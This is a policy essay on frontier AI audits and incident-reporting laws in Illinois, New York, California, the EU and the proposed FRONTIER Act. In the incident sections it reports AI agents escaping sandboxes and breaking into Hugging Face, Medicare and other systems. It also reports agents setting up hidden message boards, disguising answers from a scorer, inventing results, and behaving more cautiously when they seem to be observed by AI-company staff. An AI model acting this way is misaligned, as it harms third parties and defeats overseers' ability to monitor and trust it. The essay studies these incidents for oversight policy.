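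Actual practice is near the bottom of this scale. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 and, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The access Anthropic has given METR since October seems to have several features of AAL-2.

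The leading companies can afford audits above the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $5 million annual audit would add less than 0.2% to its costs. The developer may worry more about staff time and the risk of leaks than about the fee.

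Several of the paper's co-authors have thought harder about audits than almost anyone else, but their employers, which include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, might win work if audits became compulsory.

### Illinois: an audit the company commissions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028. Each developer chooses its auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the results and neither has a financial interest in the other.

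The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it.

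The company receives the report first. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the attorney general asks for the report, the company can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify its redactions, but the audit provisions include no procedure for the state to challenge them. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore see no more of the report than the public does, at least without starting an investigation.

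*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

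Other states have started with the auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures, reports that California has approved a public registry of AI auditors and will bar anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. A second California measure sets up working groups to develop standards for auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which its legislators could consider in early 2027.

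### The FRONTIER Act: a judge of the framework itself

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A large frontier developer would hire an auditor each year to check compliance with its own framework, on terms very similar to those in Illinois. The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it for requiring an assessment of adequacy without writing detailed technical standards into law.

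The verifier would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would propose its own tests and methods, show that it was independent of the AI industry, and convince the Under Secretary that its plan was good enough. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard comes from outside the company, but it is loose enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the company met it.

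The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time. If it recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to state in writing what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

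Officials could also see the full report and its supporting evidence on request. If they thought the public version hid too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. These provisions would fix some of the worst weaknesses in the Illinois law, because a company could not delay a bad report or redact the government's copy.

The bill has not got far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. It was still before Congress on 15 September, when OpenAI endorsed parts of it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

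If the bill did pass, it might displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have outside evaluators assess their models, including after release. This is closer to testing a model than to auditing a company. The company finds the evaluators itself and is exempt if it can't find qualified ones. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

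The White House accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026, is looser still. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

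*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

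Companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor who starts in December could help write them, but would then be checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict separation between auditing and consulting for that reason. The standards are also internal, so even a careful audit would mostly check whether a company follows its own rules.

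President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the pact legal force. As of early December, it was still voluntary.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor judges | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
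|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The company, which may also pay | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | The company first, then the state and public with redactions | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The company, which may also pay | Compliance with the company's own framework | The company first, then government and the public | Introduced in July; not law |
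| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The company, from a licensed list | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Government and the company together; the public with redactions | Introduced in July; not law |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Risks from a particular model | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | In use by signatories |
| White House accord | The company | Controls that the company promises to adopt | Not specified in the deadlines | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |

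The table omits dismissal because neither the Illinois audit provisions nor the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers restrict it. A company must always have an auditor, but it could apparently hire a different one the year after a harsh report.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

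About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

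Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

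Plants under the new system also cut pollution by about 28%. The auditors could not make plants install filters, but the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant, and it was now receiving accurate readings.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The experiment casts doubt on the Illinois law's main protection against biased auditors, a ban on fees that depend on the result. A company can influence an auditor without a secret deal if the auditor knows it could lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI audits, and think that before the market grows much larger, the industry should move away from having companies pay their auditors. The pressure could be worse than in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one plant could look for another, because an AI auditor might have only half a dozen possible clients. Rules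 in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and an auditor specializing in frontier AI could hardly avoid having such a client.

Back-checks should also transfer, at least partly. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings. If officials used that power at random, and not only when they were suspicious, every auditor would have to consider that someone might repeat its work.

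Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A technician can measure the particulates leaving a chimney and compare the number with a legal limit. AI auditors have no equivalent instrument, so two honest ones might reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A back-check would then show that they disagreed but not who was wrong, and an accuracy bonus would be even harder to design.

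Random assignment only works if there are enough auditors who can do each other's jobs. Gujarat had enough, but AI audits need specialists, and an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on data centre security. A government could instead choose from a short list of qualified teams, or rotate them between companies.

The economists also changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so legislators can't tell from the results which change they could safely leave out. Central payment alone might achieve little at METR, for instance, because it depends on the companies for access rather than fees, and a legal right of entry would do more to protect it.

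Finally, honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator had a limit to enforce. An honest audit of an AI company might find that it had fully followed a weak framework, and its regulator would have no grounds to demand anything better.

### Could audits become a ritual?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave the classic warning about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often cannot judge the quality of the work itself, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then produces whatever records the auditors need, and the audit reassures people even though the work may not have improved. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding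 more audits.

An auditor could confirm that an AI company's safety committee met before each release, received the test results and signed the right form, even if the committee approved everything put in front of it. The Illinois law makes this kind of audit more likely because it calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people in charge, but largely leaves the company to decide whether its safeguards are adequate.

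Outside checks have failed in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI company could exploit a similar gap by advertising that it had passed an audit without mentioning that the auditor spent three weeks there and accepted most of its claims unchecked. Stating the assurance level in every report would make that harder.

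Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies, including accreditation that would require basic qualifications in AI and auditing, and specialist ones in fields such as biosecurity. This would keep out obvious amateurs, but accredited professionals can also conduct audits that are mere rituals. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, for example, was among the most respected accounting firms in the world.

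They also want an overseer of auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. Power might well reply that this adds another layer of auditing, with inspectors checking whether auditors have completed their paperwork. He is probably right if the inspectors only read files, but if they sometimes repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions, their work is much closer to the back-checks in Gujarat.

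The third remedy is to pay auditors from a source other than the company. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payments from business customers. They find insurers attractive because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any one model, since hardly anyone has tested the alternatives. An insurer would care mainly about losses it might have to pay for, which could exclude the largest catastrophes.

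The FRONTIER Act would discourage empty audits by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and that the company had ignored its advice. However, the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, a small auditor might refuse to assess the most dangerous models because one mistake could bankrupt it. But fear of ruin also helps keep auditors careful, and the Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as an example of what a firm risks when it signs off on an audit.

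### Too few auditors, and models that react to them

Even a well-designed law would need people to carry it out. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, METR had between 21 and 50, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

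The people who know most about frontier models often work or have worked for the developers, and many own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, letting recent employees contribute as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, and training academics to do some of the auditing.

Legislators have partly planned for a shortage of auditors, in ways that could weaken the audits. The EU's code excuses a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers' duty to be audited would begin a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. But forcing every company to hire an auditor before enough good ones exist would encourage bad ones to enter the market, and audits can become a formality that way.

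The models' own behaviour presents a stranger difficulty. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but when users seemed to work at AI companies, models gave more cautious answers and wrote longer, more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned in that reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is "no longer visible" in newer models.

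An auditor could therefore get a more careful model than the public does without anyone at the company cheating. The small average effect does not invalidate existing tests, but an auditor looking for rare and serious misbehaviour should not ignore it. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when nothing suggests an auditor is present. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use are enough, because they do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both these samples and deliberate tests, along with access to the model's internal workings. Steinhardt admits that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

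### Applying the five questions to compulsory audits

Illinois legislators decided what the auditor must examine, which is better than letting each company negotiate the scope. But the main question is whether the company followed its own framework, so the company still sets much of the standard it is audited against. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could assess whether the framework itself was good. Under the White House accord, the companies choose both the auditors and the standards.

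Compulsory audits help most with access to evidence. An auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to documents that METR and Redwood had to negotiate for after the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act adds explicit access to staff and systems. A company could still argue about what is "reasonably necessary", or fail to mention a file that the auditor doesn't know exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, so that an auditor who is refused access without a good reason can assume the worst.

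Illinois requires the auditor's report to explain any serious departure from the rules, but the law provides for no follow-up if the explanation is poor. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to external interrogation because the company would have to respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then give a signed opinion on the response, which would also go to the government. But only the verifier would take part in that exchange, so a journalist or legislator who thought it had missed the main issue would have no right to ask questions.

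Neither measure lets the company keep a report entirely secret. In Illinois, the company redacts and publishes the report, and the law gives the auditor no separate right to publish. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could at least be sure that the government had read its full conclusions, including any that embarrassed the company.

An unfavourable audit in Illinois will have no automatic consequences. The attorney general would have to decide to seek a penalty, possibly after reading only the redacted version. The FRONTIER Act provides for fines of up to $1 million a day if a company obstructs its verifier or fails to respond. It does not itself require the company to adopt the verifier's recommendations, though the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that hires no auditor by 31 December will have broken its promise to the White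 House without breaking any law.

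## What must a company report when something goes wrong?

An incident report is supposed to reach an authority within days, while there is still time to limit the damage, whereas an annual auditor may learn about an accident months later. California has required frontier developers to file such reports since January 2026, and the European Union has a similar duty. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. But California did not require OpenAI to report the incident in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

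### The parts of a reporting duty

How useful a duty to report is depends on what triggers it, how soon the report is due, who receives it, what it must contain, who else can see it, and whether the recipient can ask for more information.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | "Serious incidents", such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
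| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | The same as New York | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | The same | The same | Events, corrective measures and, under the Code, the root cause |
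| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt; summary from 2028 | Exempt; summary from 2029 | No routine publication |
| Power to follow up | None stated | May make rules requiring more information after an incident | None stated | Can require more information |

The three state laws define the trigger in nearly identical words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of these events:

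- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

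This list leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. California also sets a 24-hour deadline, but only for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most events must hurt someone before they count as critical safety incidents, so this deadline will rarely provide early warning.

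The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* improves on California's deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred, so the company cannot easily delay the report by prolonging its inquiry. Illinois uses the same test. Many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the section on incidents sets no date later than the law's start in January 2027.

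A report to any of the three states can be very short. The company gives the date, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not have to explain the cause or say what it will change. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the law gives it no express power to demand more, and the company "may" file an amended report if it learns something new. New York's office, however, can write rules requiring more information after an incident. New York and Illinois also make large developers name a contact person for official inquiries, though neither law requires that person to answer them.

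California's act requires all frontier developers to report, but it penalizes only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The EU asks for more. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's more detailed *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise a root-cause analysis, regular updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the shortest deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*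 says the Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025.

The weakness of the EU's rules is that they leave unclear exactly which incidents count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents that September, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The guidance explicitly excludes general-purpose models.

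### Why California did not get a report on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is right about most of the definition. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the law's categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The attack resembled one of the ways the law says a catastrophe can happen, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

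The fourth kind of incident is harder to rule out, because it requires deception rather than injury. The agents had tried to disguise how they got their answers so that an automated scorer would not catch them. The exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" may not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The company could argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on an exam and does not subvert its controls. It could also argue that the attack did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a phrase that the law does not define.

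Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California judged the attack to be below the threshold. That reading is defensible, but a company will usually be the first to apply this definition, with no outsider present, and it has a strong incentive to resolve doubts in its own favour. If it decides that an incident does not qualify, it doesn't have to tell the state that it considered the question.

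A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI announced its agents' role a day after finding evidence of it, within both the 15 days that California allows and the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. New York and Illinois copied California's test for when a company must report, so if they read it as California does, they would not have received a report either.

KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also disclosed another case that week, in which an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic had reported an escape by an early version of its Mythos model, which a researcher had challenged to break out. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not show that their models had behaved better. Within days,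 Meta disclosed a breakout too.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout a model's development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

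The monitoring requirement would fix a flaw in California's rule. The 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that watches its agents less closely will discover fewer incidents and have less to report. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Extending the law to models in training would not by itself have covered the attack, because the harm was not severe enough. SB 53 already applies beyond released products, since incident reports include whether internal use of a model was involved. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident would lower the severity threshold. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, even if nobody dies.

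However, OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face attack rather closely and leaves out much else, so a law that adopted it would mainly cover similar attacks. It would not cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, as some did after 13 July, because no third party was involved. It would also not cover a model that disabled the company's monitoring, or one that copied its own weights to another computer, unless it also compromised someone else's secrets.

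State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that the law was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, according to Pho.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). California's law did not require a formal report of the attack. OpenAI left at least two other incidents unreported.

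In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the takeover with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and nothing suggested serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the takeover.

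Hennis, who writes for a training company, believed that OpenAI had reported it anyway. Euractiv states that the company had not, and that the report concerned Hugging Face. Euractiv is probably more reliable, since it was following the matter with the Commission, but even people who follow the subject professionally could not agree on which accident the company had reported. The Commission had confirmed that it held a report without saying when it arrived or which provision applied.

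The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

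Whether OpenAI broke the rules depends on what the agents did and on how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Euractiv wrote that the law is not entirely clear about the required seriousness, and suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account is accurate, there was little to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which under the Code should prompt a company to reconsider its own risk assessments, as Hennis explains, but does not require a separate report to the AI Office. So OpenAI's version of the facts largely determined whether it owed a report, and the AI Office might never have questioned that version if outsiders had not investigated.

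The Commission seems to have noticed the problem. Its spokesperson for digital policy, Thomas Regnier, said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they will take. The same month, OpenAI published more cases of misbehaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

### Telling the people affected

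In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The incident rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU would not have ended that silence. They require the company to notify the jurisdiction's own authorities, but not to warn the organisation its model has harmed or that organisation's government. Hugging Face had a similar experience over a shorter period. It found the intruder, shut it out and called in the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

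Requiring developers to warn victims would be a modest addition to these laws, and perhaps the most useful one. A hospital or software company that learns of a break-in within days can change its passwords and check what the intruder copied. After three months, it may have deleted the records it needs for that check. The victim also has its own evidence and no reason to protect the developer, so it can dispute the developer's account, as Hugging Face could when it published a technical history of the attack.

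### Finding the cause

A notice that an incident occurred does little to explain its cause, which other incidents may share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from isolated environments or gave themselves extra privileges, while others invented results or hid what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information for the study.

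After the Hugging Face attack, METR also proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal calls for independent researchers to lead or review a search for the root cause of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether a particular round of training had rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause or only the symptom.

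This requires much more access than an ordinary evaluation. Investigators would run the models themselves to see if the behaviour recurred in similar situations. They would read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated tools to search the training records for earlier incidents of the same kind. In the most thorough investigations, the developer would remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour disappeared. Without access to the main model or its training data, the investigators at OpenAI could describe the agents' reasoning but not establish where it came from.

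METR does this sort of work, so it stands to gain from the proposal, but the reasoning is sound. If training taught the agents to treat every obstacle as something to get around, a better-isolated test environment would hide the problem until the agents found another way out.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Because nobody could investigate every incident this thoroughly, someone has to decide which ones warrant a full investigation, and the company should not make that decision alone.

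In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues say that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about the serious ones. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to triage that information.

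Triage should consider what an incident reveals about a model as well as the harm it caused. This includes whether the behaviour is new or recurring, and what the model could have done with more access. Ranking incidents by harm alone would have given the German wiki a low priority, since the damage was a dormant website full of messages between agents. But the wiki was an early sign that OpenAI's agents would find unauthorised ways to communicate, and in July they used another improvised message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. An emergency office used to handling wildfires and earthquakes will need technical staff to make such judgements. It will also need reports of harmless incidents, which SB 53 mostly does not require.

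### Employees as a source

The victim revealed the Hugging Face attack, and outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. In both cases the agents had left traces on systems that OpenAI did not own. When an incident stays inside a company's network, its employees may be the only people who can report it.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion.

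A developer may not punish employees covered by the law for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, give monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints every quarter with all directors except those accused in them.

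The difficulty is that the law defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a member of the safety team but probably not an engineer on a coding product who notices an agent in a customer's private files. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

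California already protects other employees who report a violation of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 preserves that right, so "illusion" is too strong. The engineer could safely report that the company had ignored its own safety framework. But the older protection applies only when an employee suspects a violation. If an incident is dangerous but lawful, only covered employees have the new protection, and the Hugging Face attack shows how serious an incident can be without triggering the duty to report. Ordinary employees therefore have the least protection when they report incidents that the company has no duty to disclose.

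The act also protects covered employees only when they report to recipients on its list. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office must accept incident reports from any member of the public. Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee but adds its emergency management agency to the list. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower section.

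The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who reports a serious danger to any agency that receives the company's own reports. These reports would be confidential and go to officials who already handle trade secrets, so companies would have less reason to worry about disgruntled staff leaking them.

### Would broader duties backfire?

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. A developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once, and many of them will do something they shouldn't. If the developer had to report every incident, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read. A company could also comply fully while burying its one serious incident among hundreds of minor ones.

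That is a reason not to send everything to the government immediately, but companies could still record everything. The Code already separates the serious incidents that a company must report from the near misses that it should consider in its own risk assessments. A legislature could go further and require companies to keep a log of near misses, send the regulator a periodic summary, and show it the full log on request. The regulator would then have a manageable number of urgent reports and could still check how companies had classified the rest. An official who had seen log entries for the wiki and for unauthorised message boards during training might have started asking questions before July.

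The worry that mandatory reporting discourages candour is harder to dismiss, because engineers write more cautiously about mistakes when they expect a prosecutor to read the report than when they expect only colleagues to. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive every incident report and is also the only official who can sue under the law. None of the three states penalises a company merely for having an incident, but a frank report could reveal that the company had broken its own safety framework, which does carry a penalty.

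To reassure companies, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European rules on data breaches, under which notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The states rely more on secrecy, exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Secrecy probably encourages fuller reports, but it also means that neither the public nor the victim can tell whether a company described an incident honestly.

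A badly designed duty would make companies less candid, but their record without one is not encouraging. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, when the truth was likely to come out anyway. Australia waited about three months. In its November lawsuit, California alleges that there were further incidents OpenAI did not disclose. A sensible compromise would be to treat prompt and complete reports leniently and to fine companies much more than $1 million for concealment, since that sum is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

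### The five questions for incident reports

Legislators decide what an incident report must contain, but the state laws require very little, and the company first decides whether it has to report at all. The EU's requirements are better and include an explanation of why the incident happened, but its unclear reporting threshold gives companies similar discretion.

The company also controls most of the evidence. A state office receives the company's brief description, without the transcripts or logs behind it. Victims, outside researchers and employees can sometimes supply evidence the company did not choose, which is why the gaps in whistleblower protection matter so much.

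In all three states, a company must say why it thinks an incident qualifies, but it need not justify the decisions that led to the incident or explain a decision not to report one. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can press a company for more, as it could with OpenAI over RubyGems even without a formal report.

The company cannot veto publication, but the law limits what officials can publish. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Their annual summary must be anonymous, so the public could learn from it that a frontier model had deceived its developer, but not which model or developer was involved.

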